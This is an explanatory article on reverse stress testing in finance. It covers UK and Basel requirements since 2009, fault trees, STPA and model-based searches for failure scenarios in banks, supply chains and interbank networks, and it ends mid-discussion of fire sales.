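# Reverse stress testing and unforeseen interaction failures

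## What reverse stress testing is and what supervisors have required since 2009

Reverse stress testing is a risk management method in which a financial firm starts with a failure, such as becoming unable to trade, and searches for events that could plausibly cause it. An ordinary, or forward, stress test starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates the damage. UK supervisors have asked for reverse stress tests since 2009, as has the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body in which central banks and supervisors agree common rules for banks. They introduced the requirement in response to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' losses far exceeded the estimates from their forward tests.

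### Forward and backward

In 2009 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, judged banks against an imagined recession. As City AM reported in *FSA reveals stress model*, the economy in that scenario shrank by 6%, unemployment rose to 12%, house prices fell by half and commercial property lost 60% of its value. In a test like this, analysts work out what the recession would do to a bank's loans and investments, and then how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money in the bank. The bank does not have to pay it back, so it absorbs losses first. Regulators call the highest-quality part Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) and compare it with the bank's assets, after weighting each asset by how risky it is:

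CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A hypothetical bank with £10 billion of CET1 capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 10%. If it loses £3 billion in the recession and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to 7%. Supervisors compare that figure with a hurdle rate, the lowest ratio they will accept under stress. With a hurdle rate of 6%, the bank passes. The Bank of England (BoE) runs a forward test of the largest UK banks every other year, as described in *BoE's approach to stress testing the UK banking system*. The results help the authorities decide how much spare capital banks should hold.

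A reverse test of the same bank starts from the failure, a ratio below 6%. Simple subtraction shows that any loss above £4 billion would cause it. Finding scenarios that could produce such a loss is harder. A housing crash could cost the bank that much, and so could a rogue trader, the default of a few large borrowers, or moderate losses from all three in the same year. A forward test gives one loss figure for each scenario, at least within a given model, but any number of scenarios can lead to the same failure, so a person or program has to supply them.

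### How the requirement arose

The Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group, an industry body, recommended reverse stress tests in August 2008. The FSA took up the idea in a consultation that December. According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, the regulator thought firms were testing themselves against stresses that were too short and too mild, and that most had not seriously challenged their business models. It also suspected moral hazard, with managers preparing for moderate trouble and assuming the public authorities would step in during a severe crisis.

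In May 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published a longer diagnosis, *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*. It reported that before the crisis, the scenarios banks called severe typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings. Most models relied on historical relationships, and the recent history was calm. Many banks tested each business line separately and never combined the results. Risk managers struggled to get harsher scenarios past senior managers, who often considered extreme or innovative scenarios implausible.

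A reverse test changes that last argument, since nobody has to agree that the bank will fail before discussing how it might. The Committee's ninth principle told banks to work out which scenarios could threaten their viability, and "thereby uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". The Committee supported this large claim with an illustration. A bank with a large holding of complex credit products could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, then checked whether its hedges would still work in a market with few buyers, where trading partners might themselves default. The illustration is sensible, but by 2009, when the Committee wrote it, everyone knew which products to ask about. The Committee also reported that some banks had used such tests successfully to find concentrations of risk, but gave no details.

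In December 2009 the FSA published its final policy, PS09/20. *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* (Langton, 2009) reported that firms had 12 months to comply. *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime* (Hamilton, 2010) explained that the regulator wanted the tests mainly to improve firms' planning, and only secondarily to inform decisions about how much capital they needed. The rule, preserved as the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010), came into force on 14 December 2010 for banks, building societies and most insurers. Larger investment firms had until 28 March 2011.

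### The rules today

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, now supervises UK banks in place of the abolished FSA. In August 2015 it carried the old rule into its own rulebook almost word for word. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a bank must test its business plan to failure by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the bank is willing to bear, the bank must act to prevent or reduce that risk. Senior management or the governing body must review and approve the test at least once a year.

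Since 20 January 2026, small domestic banks have had to run the test only every two years, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026). The regulator's guidance in *The ICAAP and the SREP for SDDTs*, which takes full effect on 1 January 2027, also lets them do a more qualitative test, because smaller firms often lack the means for a full quantitative one.

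The current Basel text is *Stress testing* (2026), a chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's consolidated guidelines. It defines reverse stress testing much as it was defined in 2009, as starting from a pre-defined adverse outcome for an institution, such as insolvency, and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. Committee members have agreed to implement the Basel standards in full, but guidelines only supplement those standards, and the Committee does not monitor whether countries adopt them. The chapter therefore does not bind banks the way the UK duty does.

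The newer Basel chapter also makes weaker claims about what reverse tests can find. The Committee now recommends them to help identify a bank's "core vulnerabilities", and the passages on reverse testing no longer include the 2009 promise about interactions among risks. The chapter treats system-wide feedback mainly as something for the authorities to model. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015) asks firms to consider feedback effects in the chapter on forward tests. For reverse tests, it suggests that a firm "could" look at the failure of a major trading partner, or at a market disruption that follows the failure of a major participant.

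### The procedure, step by step

None of these rules gives much detail on how to carry out the search. The best guide is the Financial Services Authority's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers the regulator gave to firms' questions at workshops in 2010.

A firm begins by defining its own failure. For the Financial Services Authority (FSA), a firm fails when the market loses confidence in it, so that others refuse to trade with it or provide it with capital. This can happen while the firm still has money, so the FSA did not want firms to equate failure with running out of capital. It offered three places to start: a cause (investors see that the firm has lent too much to a risky sector), a consequence (trading partners refuse to deal with it, or do so only on ruinous terms) or an impact (new business stops and revenue dries up). For insurers, the FSA's consultation draft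 added that an adverse audit opinion or the loss of a licence might begin a decline that could not be stopped. The search is therefore harder than it was for the invented bank above, because no formula gives the point at which others stop trusting a bank, whereas subtraction can show how large a loss takes a ratio below 6%.

Next, the firm should gather a wide range of scenarios. The FSA expected firms to look three to five years ahead but also to consider sudden events, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud. In one scenario, the firm could take too little risk and lose its business to competitors that take more. Board members should contribute their own ideas.

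The firm then applies management actions to each scenario. These are steps it says it would take under stress, such as selling assets or cutting dividends. A scenario meets the requirement only if the firm still fails after taking every action currently available to it. A firm that overestimates how well these actions would work will therefore exclude scenarios that would actually cause it to fail.

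The firm then narrows the wide set down to the most relevant, severe and plausible scenarios and analyses those in detail. The Financial Services Authority did not require firms to document scenarios they had dismissed as too unlikely, although it thought they might want to keep a record. Firms can therefore still reject scenarios as implausible at this stage, as senior managers did with harsh scenarios before 2008, and a strange but correct idea can be dropped without any record of it.

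The firm also has to say how likely the surviving scenarios are, but it does not have to put a probability on any of them. A ranking will do. A little notation shows why a ranking is so much easier, and what it leaves out. Let F be the firm's failure and S a scenario that always ends in failure. Then

P(S | F) = P(S) ÷ P(F)

The left side is the probability that S was the route, given that the firm has failed. P(F), the firm's total probability of failing, is the same for every scenario, so the firm can rank its scenarios without knowing it. But P(F) includes every route to failure, including any that nobody has listed, so a firm could rank its scenarios perfectly without knowing how much of its risk of failing they account for. A ranking alone also can't show whether the risk of failure is unacceptably high, which the rule requires firms to judge.

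Finally, the board or senior management signs off the exercise. The FSA recommended that the board do this, and expected it to challenge the results as well as approve them. The firm then uses the remaining scenarios to strengthen the management actions that fell short, or to prepare new ones. The FSA said it would not use the results to raise capital requirements directly, but it might compare firms' submissions to look for common themes, such as a supplier whose collapse would bring down several of its customers.

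### Interaction failures

An interaction failure arises from how several firms or systems respond to one another, even if each works as intended. It differs from the failure of a shared supplier, which can hurt many firms at once without any of them reacting to another. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision described an example from the crisis in a footnote. Banks could not tell who ultimately owned the troubled mortgage investments, so they stopped lending one another enough money and hoarded cash. The hoarding made funding scarcer for all of them. Amid that much doubt, hoarding was reasonable for a single bank, and a review of its controls might have found nothing wrong.

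### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

People often call failures like this unforeseen, but the word covers at least three situations.

An unexamined combination is a failure whose parts are all known but which nobody has considered together. Before the crisis, banks bought protection on their credit products from monolines, specialist insurers that guaranteed debts. People already knew that a credit product could go bad and that an insurer could weaken. The Committee noted that both happened at the same time, so the protection lost its value when banks needed it, and that stress tests usually left out this kind of link.

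When people underestimate the size of a failure, they know the mechanism but misjudge its speed or scale. Pre-crisis tests either assumed that banks would always be able to sell securities built from pools of loans, or allowed that the market might seize up but badly underestimated how long it would take to recover. The Committee's warning about a "failure of imagination" is mostly about this kind of error, since the Committee feared that banks would underestimate how likely and how severe extreme events are.

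An unconceived mechanism is a way of failing that nobody involved has thought of. Clear examples are hard to find, because after a crisis it usually emerges that someone had described the mechanism beforehand. Most of what the Committee reported about 2008 looks more like neglected combinations and misjudged sizes.

Whether a failure was unforeseen depends largely on who counts as involved. At some banks, the retail lenders were already cutting back on US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by those loans. The retail lenders had partly seen the problem that the traders missed. If the two groups had searched for problems together, they might have found it without anyone having a new idea.

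### The question and five answers to it

Can a search that starts from a defined failure find interaction failures that are unforeseen in each of these senses, or does it find only failures that analysts have already imagined? The question was first asked about banks, but it applies equally to AI agents (AI systems that act towards a goal with some independence from people) once many of them act on the same markets or services. There are five main positions, some of which are compatible.

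- Starting from the failure leads people to causes that they would otherwise dismiss or never reach.
- A computer model should do the searching, because it can work through combinations of known factors that no committee would think to list.
- A backward search returns only causes that someone has thought of, whether that person sits on the committee or built the model, so unconceived mechanisms stay out of reach.
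- One firm cannot find a failure made by many firms' reactions, because its test assumes that the others will not change their behaviour in response to the same stress.
- Firms should fix the outcome and leave the cause open, by preparing to keep the disruption of an important service within a set limit whatever has caused it.

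## The case for starting from the failure

Financial supervisors argue for starting from the failure mainly because people who choose their own stress scenarios tend to choose mild ones. Supervisors drew this lesson from the years before 2008. Engineers have a different reason. Starting from an accident helps them find dangerous combinations of faults that each look harmless alone.

### Why bankers chose mild scenarios

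*Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) gives three reasons banks' stress tests failed: disaster myopia, the difficulty of tracing risks through a network of firms, and poor incentives. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, presented it at a conference on stress testing.

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, defined disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of shocks, which are rare events with very large effects. They traced it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so their estimate drops as the last disaster recedes. Once a probability looks low enough, they also treat it as zero and save their attention for other things. Competition makes the problem worse, because a bank that charges borrowers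 extra to build a reserve against a rare shock loses business to banks that ignore the shock, and may be gone before the shock occurs.

Their example was cross-border lending in the 1970s. Around the time of the 1982 debt crisis, eight of the ten largest US banks disclosed that their loans to just five struggling countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia) exceeded their equity. At three of the banks, the loans came to more than twice their equity. A banker who asked in 1981 what could wipe out the bank could have found the answer in its loan book.

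Haldane showed how a calm period could mislead even a conscientious bank. The FSA required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year stress. In the 25 years before 2007, the UK economy's worst contraction was 1.4%. In records going back to 1857, the average one-in-25-year contraction was 3.8%. A bank that followed the rule using recent data could therefore test itself against a recession little more than a third as deep as that long-run average.

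Starting from the failure avoids this problem, because managers have to explain the bank's collapse however unlikely they find it. Psychologists have tested whether people think of more causes this way.

Nobody has proved that disaster myopia was to blame, though. Guttentag and Herring conceded that nobody could demonstrate it even after a shock, because the shock's true probability remains unknown. Haldane also tells a story that suggests a different cause. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA asked banks at a seminar why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that staff had no incentive to show management a severe test, because if such a shock came, they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

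A reverse test is a weaker remedy for bad incentives than for short memories. It does let risk managers justify discussing the bank's collapse, since the regulator has demanded it. But bankers who expect a rescue have little reason to search hard for ways the bank could fail, and they can always offer a scenario so outlandish that nobody needs to act on it. Haldane endorsed the FSA's reverse tests in a single sentence, as a way to find weak points in a bank's balance sheet. For risks that spread between firms, he instead proposed a common scenario that banks would run in several rounds, with their reactions in one round adding to the stress in the next.

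### From a large loss to a combination

In 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision made a stronger claim than Haldane about hidden risks and their interactions. It wrote that a reverse test "leads to events with contagion and systemic implications". It did not explain why, but the likely reason is the size of the loss.

A well-capitalised bank can absorb most single shocks. The hypothetical bank, which breaches its hurdle rate if it loses more than £4 billion, might lose £2 billion in a housing crash, £1.5 billion if several large borrowers defaulted and £1 billion to a rogue trader. Only all three losses together, at £4.5 billion, would cause a breach. An analyst who has to explain the failure must therefore combine them and consider what could make them happen in the same year, which a forward test of each shock by itself would not require. For example, a housing crash might bankrupt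 the large borrowers and tempt a trader to hide losses.

Before the crisis, most firms had not examined how several shocks at once would affect them, according to a 2005 survey that Haldane cited. *FSA plans reverse stress tests* reported that the FSA, in its 2008 consultation, also found that firms' tests ignored how risks outside their trading books depended on one another.

In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) make the same case for today's banks. They consider reverse stress testing most valuable where risks interact, because severe outcomes may then come from combinations that conventional scenarios are unlikely to capture. The European Central Bank took a similar approach in its 2026 exercise, asking 110 banks to find geopolitical events that could reduce their CET1 ratios by at least three percentage points.

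The Basel Committee also listed the areas where reverse tests help most, including new products that have never been through a bad period and business lines where the usual models show an exceptionally good trade-off between risk and return. These are sensible choices, since a forward test that relies on historical data will make such businesses look safest only because the data contain no disaster.

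### Fault trees

Engineers have a more exact way to work backward, called fault tree analysis. They start with the failure they want to avoid, the top event, and break it into causes, then break those into further causes, until they reach basic events that they do not divide further. An AND gate connects causes to the event above them when all of them must occur to produce it, and an OR gate connects them when any one is enough.

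Consider a bank with large payments to make by the end of the day. The top event is that it runs out of cash. The bank has three ways to raise more and fails only if it loses all three, so they sit below an AND gate. Below each of them, an OR gate lists what could go wrong:

- The bank can take overnight loans from other banks. It loses this source if a rumour of heavy losses spreads (R) or its own dealing system breaks down (S).
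- It can draw on a standby credit line from a partner bank. It loses this source if the rumour spreads (R), because the contract then lets the partner withdraw, or if the partner itself has failed (P).
- It can sell bonds. It loses this source if the bond market freezes (M).

In symbols:

Failure = (R or S) and (R or P) and M

which simplifies to

Failure = (R and M) or (S and P and M)

A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event from it would prevent the failure. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {R, M} and {S, P, M}, so no single fault can bring the bank down, and R and M are the only pair that can.

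The rumour removes two of the bank's three apparently separate defences at once, so two faults are enough to defeat all three. Testing the defences one at a time would miss this, because the bank can sell bonds if the rumour spreads and borrow if the bond market freezes. A careful person might notice the problem without a tree when there are only four basic events, but 100 basic events form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many for a committee to discuss. The algebra picks out the combinations that matter, and a computer can apply the same idea to much larger models.

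A tree is less reliable for estimating how likely the failure is. Suppose each basic event has a 1% chance of occurring on the day. If the events are independent, the probability that the rumour and the market freeze coincide is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if a frozen market makes people nervous, so that half of all freezes set off a rumour about this bank, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. The cut sets are the same in both cases, so an analyst who overlooks how people react to the freeze will get the wrong probability from a correctly drawn tree.

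### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader criticism of fault trees and the other traditional tools of safety engineering in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Most of these tools are 50 to 70 years old, and they assume that accidents happen because some component fails. Leveson argues that accidents increasingly happen while every component does what its designers intended. The *STPA Primer* calls these "component interaction accidents", and they are the engineering counterpart of interaction failures among firms.

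One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance when gas began to build up inside it. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas in the reactor. The relief valves worked too, but the pressure rose too fast for them, and the reactor exploded.

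Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also starts from the loss, but it treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them.
2. Analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands affect and what feedback comes back. Managers and regulators can appear in it alongside software and machines.
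3. For each command, the analysts work out when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four possibilities: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon.
4. They look for scenarios that would lead a controller to act this way. Often the controller has a mistaken picture of the situation, because feedback is missing, late or wrong.

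At Moerdijk, the command "close the gas outlet" was safe when liquid threatened the flare and unsafe when pressure was rising. An analyst can identify both conditions without imagining that anything breaks. The same step would add to the bank's fault tree, which includes selling bonds only as a defence that might be unavailable. An STPA analyst would also consider when selling could do harm, and one plausible answer is when other banks are selling too.

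Leveson thinks the best comparison with an older method comes from Jamal and colleagues (2022), who studied a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, experts had carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the process industry's usual method, in which a team looks for harmful deviations from normal conditions, such as "no flow". The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas whenever another unit, the methanator, shut down. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire at the plant.

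A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience of their method. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well. According to Leveson, both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections that the plant later made. The HAZOP team gave too little attention to conflicting commands, such as an automatic shutdown that coincides with an operator's order to open a valve.

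The result is impressive, but the test favoured STPA. The researchers compared the two methods on an incident that the plant's HAZOP had already missed, so STPA could not do worse. A fairer comparison would include incidents that STPA had missed. Leveson also gives no count of STPA's recommendations to compare with the 436, so it is hard to tell how many false alarms came with the correct warning. Leveson invented STPA, so the account is not neutral.

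The wider evidence has similar limits. Leveson and Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious, saying that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that many of the published ones are weak, often because the STPA teams were inexperienced or the systems were too simple. In a 2014 review of STPA and three older methods for VTT, a Finnish research centre, Teikari reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that the older methods ignored.

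None of these comparisons isolates the effect of starting from the failure. Fault trees also start from the failure, yet Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, criticises them for overlooking important causes, such as flawed requirements. STPA's advantage seems to come mostly from modelling commands, feedback and mistaken beliefs as well as broken parts. A bank that starts from its own failure but considers only its own losses would gain little of that advantage.

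### Which unforeseen failures the case covers

The case is strongest for combinations of events that no one has examined. Once analysts have drawn a fault tree, Boolean algebra gives its minimal cut sets, which cover every combination of the listed events that would cause the failure, including those no one had considered.

Starting from the failure only partly solves the problem of underestimated sizes. The test starts from a loss large enough to matter, so the bank cannot assume a small one. But people still have to judge how fast events will move and how likely they are. An analyst who puts the chance of the rumour and the market freeze occurring together at 1 in 10,000 may drop the pair as implausible, when the true figure is 1 in 200. Disaster myopia can therefore return when the bank narrows down its scenarios.

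The case is much weaker for mechanisms nobody has thought of, as Moerdijk shows. Everyone there believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid that staff used to warm the reactor, would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. A fault tree based on that belief would have had no branch for the reaction. STPA might have done a little better, because closing the gas outlet is dangerous whatever causes the pressure to rise. Still, analysts who thought a runaway reaction impossible would have had little reason to investigate that danger further. Some people already knew of the possibility, since the changed catalyst had led to similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell sites.

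Critics of backward searches can therefore reply that a tree contains only the events that analysts put into it. The algebra could pair the rumour with the market freeze in the bank's tree because someone had listed both, but it could not have added a fifth event.

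## The case for letting a model search backward

A fault tree treats each event as either happening or not. But interest rates, house prices and exchange rates can move by any amount and in any combination, so someone has to choose which scenarios to test. Supporters of computer searches want to take this choice away from people. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (Grigat and Caccioli, 2017) argues that searching backward through a model "removes the arbitrariness" from the selection of shocks. The bank's exposures determine how much damage each scenario does, and a probability distribution determines how likely it is. A manager who finds the result far-fetched then has to dispute the exposures or the probabilities.

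### The most likely way to lose a given amount

A reverse stress test looks for the most likely shock that would cause at least a given loss. That shock is also the most likely explanation once the bank has failed, according to the formula for ranking scenarios.

Consider a hypothetical bank that faces two shocks, a rise in interest rates (x₁) and a fall in house prices (x₂). Both are in standard deviations, so a shock of 1 is unremarkable and a shock of 3 is very rare. The bank loses £2 billion for each unit of x₁ and £1 billion for each unit of x₂:

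Loss = 2x₁ + x₂

Many pairs of shocks would cost it £7 billion, including (3.5, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 7). To choose among them, the search needs information about how the two shocks move together. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance matrix S, a table of the shocks' variances and covariances, then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere.

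Under a normal distribution, the likelihood of a pair of shocks x is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is its Mahalanobis distance from today's conditions. This distance is given by d² = x'S⁻¹x, where S is the covariance matrix of the shocks. It is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlation, so a pair of shocks that usually occur together counts as closer than a pair that rarely do. Likelihood falls as distance grows, so the most likely pair that causes the loss is the closest one that does.

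Write the exposures as w = (2, 1), so that the loss is w'x. The closest shock causes a loss of exactly L, because a shock that overshot could shrink a little, become more likely and still do enough damage. At the closest point, sliding along the line of equal losses cannot shorten the distance. That requires S⁻¹x to be a multiple of w, say kw, which gives x = kSw. Putting this into w'x = L gives k = L ÷ (w'Sw), and so

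x* = S w L / (w'S w)

with a distance of L ÷ √(w'Sw).

For this bank, Sw = (2.5, 2) and w'Sw = 7. With L = 7, the answer is x* = (2.5, 2), at a distance of 2.65 standard deviations. An analyst who looked only at interest rates would have needed a rate shock of 3.5, at a distance of 4.04, which is about a hundred times less likely. Without the correlation, the answer would be (2.8, 1.4), at a distance of 3.13. House prices play a larger part with the correlation because they tend to fall when rates rise.

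Now suppose that higher rates do more damage once house prices have fallen, because borrowers who cannot keep up their payments can no longer sell for enough to clear the debt. An interaction term captures this:

Loss = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

The shock (2.5, 2) now costs £12 billion. Multiplying both parts by t gives a loss of 7t + 5t² billion pounds, which reaches £7 billion at t ≈ 0.67. About 67% of the original shock is therefore enough, at a distance of 1.79. A normal variable exceeds 2.65 standard deviations about once in 245 draws and 1.79 about once in 27, so a remote danger has become a fairly ordinary one. A search over all directions with the new equation finds a slightly closer shock, (1.60, 1.46), at a distance of 1.77.

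A search cannot find any of this if its model omits the term. It returns (2.5, 2) with the same apparent precision as before, and more computing power does not help because the error is in the equation.

### The formula applied to copper

*Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, weighting every supplier equally, to examine what could cut US imports of copper wire by 5%, 20% or 50%. The analysis works back from wire to refined copper, unrefined copper and ore. At each stage, the formula divides a buyer's loss among its direct suppliers, and each supplier's share becomes the loss to explain at the next stage back. The covariances come from monthly trade records for 2018 to 2024.

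At the wire stage, a 50% loss would most likely involve about 85,000 tonnes of Canadian wire and 9,000 tonnes of Mexican wire, which is unsurprising because Canada supplies most of what the US imports. At the ore stage, Brazil, Turkey and Spain ranked highest, although Chile is the major ore producer in the model. Smith and colleagues conclude that many small and medium suppliers failing together can do as much harm as the failure of a dominant one. A manager watching the biggest supplier would miss this kind of unexamined combination.

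But the formula gives a supplier a large share of the loss if its exports have varied a lot and have tended to move with those of others. A big producer gets a small share if its exports were steady between 2018 and 2024. If its mines closed for the first time in 2027, the covariances would not have reflected that risk. Disaster myopia can therefore affect a search through the data even when no manager influences the scenarios.

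The ore results were also fragile. When Smith and colleagues repeated the calculation with 1,000 slightly altered covariance matrices, the five most likely sources of a 5% loss became Canada, the US, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea. Of these, only the US had been in the original top five.

The paper says the method works "without being limited by the imagination of what could go wrong". Canada is a good test of that claim. The trade records show no copper entering the country for its wire production, perhaps because Canada refines its own or the records are incomplete. The backward search therefore stops at Canadian wire production, the largest source of the loss, and whatever might disrupt that production lies outside the model.

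### When history is a poor guide

Other researchers have tried to build scenarios in which many markets move together realistically. In *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, Sparviero and Viola (2025) fix a fall in one market and compute the most likely moves in the rest. Their method starts from a shock rather than a bank's failure, but the mathematics is similar. In one test they imposed an 11% fall in European government bonds over 58 trading days, modelled on August to October 2022. In the median simulation, European shares rose by 12% and US shares by 11%, because bonds and shares had tended to move in opposite directions in the five years of data.

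In the actual episode, shares fell too. The simulations included that outcome, with European shares falling by at least 22% in the worst 5% of them. But a treasurer who looked only at the central scenario would have expected shares to cushion the loss on bonds. The most likely scenario is a poor choice when the danger is that a familiar relationship will break down.

A related problem is that the normal distribution makes extreme values of different variables coincide too rarely. In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Deo (2026) approaches this with large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how rare events come about. Deo shows that as a loss becomes more extreme, the scenarios that cause it cluster more tightly around the few most likely ways of producing it. The paper defines a scenario as plausible if it lies near one of those clusters.

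Deo's method stretches ordinary observations. The largest shock in each grows by a chosen factor and the smaller ones grow by less, so the same shocks still dominate. With a factor of 2, for example, an observation of (9, 1) becomes roughly (18, 1.23). The method then keeps the stretched observations that cause the target loss.

Deo tested the stretching method on a simulated reinsurance market with 10 sources of risk and 30 firms, at a loss expected once in 1,000 draws. A standard generator gave each risk the right distribution but linked the risks as a normal distribution would. None of its 100,000 scenarios reached that loss, although about 100 should have. The stretching method reproduced the pattern of extreme losses from 1,000 observations or fewer. It also did better than the standard generator on simulated networks of 30 banks, at a loss expected once in 100 draws.

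This is good evidence that a search can reach combinations more severe than any in its data. It does not show that the method would find the right ones in a real market. Deo generated the data from a known distribution and gave the method the exact equation for the losses, whereas a bank has to estimate both.

### More than one route to the same loss

A search that returns only the best answer can also leave out others that are nearly as likely. In the two-shock example without the interaction term, a shock of 2.33 to both rates and house prices also costs £7 billion, and is 88% as likely as the best answer. Hurlin and colleagues call the best answer the design point, a term from structural engineering for the likeliest way a structure could fail. They recommend also collecting every scenario that breaches the capital limit and is almost as likely. Some of these may be quite different crises,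 which matters to a board because preparing for one may not help at all with another.

Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, studied a bank's currency portfolios and found that one, made up of five currencies, lost heavily on some days when the Canadian and Australian exchange rates rose and on other days when they fell. Most of the days in one of these two groups came from the winter of 2015–16 or the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. A single most likely scenario would have covered only one of these directions, so they split the data into two groups and searched each separately.

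### A network of 44 banks

The losses described so far came from shocks to one bank or one buyer. Finding an interaction failure requires a model in which one firm's trouble affects another. Grigat and Caccioli built such a model for 44 large European banks, using 2015 data.

1. They collected each bank's equity and its total lending to and borrowing from other banks. The data did not show who had lent to whom, so an algorithm filled in the individual loans to match the totals.
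2. They divided each loan by the lender's equity. If bank A's loan to bank B equals 30% of A's equity and B loses a tenth of its own equity, A writes down the loan by a tenth and loses 3% of its equity (in the simplest version of the rule). The table of all these ratios is the leverage matrix.
3. They let the losses spread in rounds. A's loss reduces the value of what A owes to others, so its lenders write down their loans in the next round.
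4. They fixed the outcome, such as every bank losing at least 10% of its equity by a certain date.
5. They searched for the smallest series of outside shocks that would produce it, measuring size by adding up the squares of the changes in each bank's outside losses from one round to the next.

The result depends heavily on the largest eigenvalue of the leverage matrix, which is roughly the factor by which the network multiplies losses in each round, once they have had time to spread. If all banks lend the same multiple of their equity to one another, the eigenvalue is that multiple. Suppose an outside loss hits every bank in the first round and persists. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, an outside loss of 5.2% of equity leaves the banks' equity down 10% after five rounds, but if it is 1.5, a loss of 0.76% is enough.

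*DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015) showed why 1 is the dividing line. Below 1, losses eventually shrink with each round and the shock dies out, while above 1 they grow until at least one bank defaults, whatever the initial shock. In the paper's model of 183 European banks, the network multiplied the losses from a small shock about threefold in normal periods and sixfold during the financial crisis.

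Grigat and Caccioli found that as the eigenvalue rises, the smallest dangerous shock shrinks and concentrates on fewer banks. At an eigenvalue of 1.5, shocks to only ten of the 44 banks produced at least half of the total loss. They then added 5% to the system's capital, either evenly or in proportion to each bank's share of the shock. The two methods worked about equally well when the eigenvalue was below 1, but above 1 the targeted method reduced losses much more. The comparison somewhat favors the targeted method, since they measured losses under the same scenario they had used to choose the targets.

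The guessed loans are a more serious weakness. The algorithm made every bank lend to every other, which real banks do not do. Grigat and Caccioli checked their ranking of banks by changing each bank's equity at random by up to 10%, and banks moved by less than one place on average, but they did not test other patterns of lending between the banks.

Losses may also grow less smoothly than this model allows. In *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026) fix the size of a shock to asset prices and find the version that does the most damage. Their method needs no probabilities, only a limit on how far prices can move. In their model, each bank pays what it owes if it can, and otherwise divides what it has among its creditors. A supervisor can plot the worst loss against the size of the shock, then read the curve backward to find the smallest shock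 that causes a given loss.

For moderate shocks, the curve consists of straight pieces that get steeper. It bends where another bank starts to default or where a different mix of price changes becomes the most damaging. Once a shock is large enough that some bank cannot cover its debts outside the network, the curve can jump, and a supervisor who extrapolated from milder tests would then badly underestimate the loss. A search can correct this underestimate if the model's payment rules are right. Calafiore and colleagues can compute the curve exactly for small networks by checking every pattern of insolvency, and they give upper and lower bounds for larger ones.

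### Banks that sell and adjust

The banks in these networks write down loans and default, but they never try to save themselves. In *Reverse stress testing*, Baes and Schaanning (2023) modelled banks that do, and that hurt one another in the process through fire sales (forced sales at falling prices).

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital, under a rule that assets may not exceed 20 times capital. If it loses £1 billion on its loans, it has £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital, which supports only £80 billion of assets. A £1 billion loss therefore forces it to sell £19 billion of assets. The sales push down prices, other banks that hold the same assets lose money, and some of them may have to sell too.

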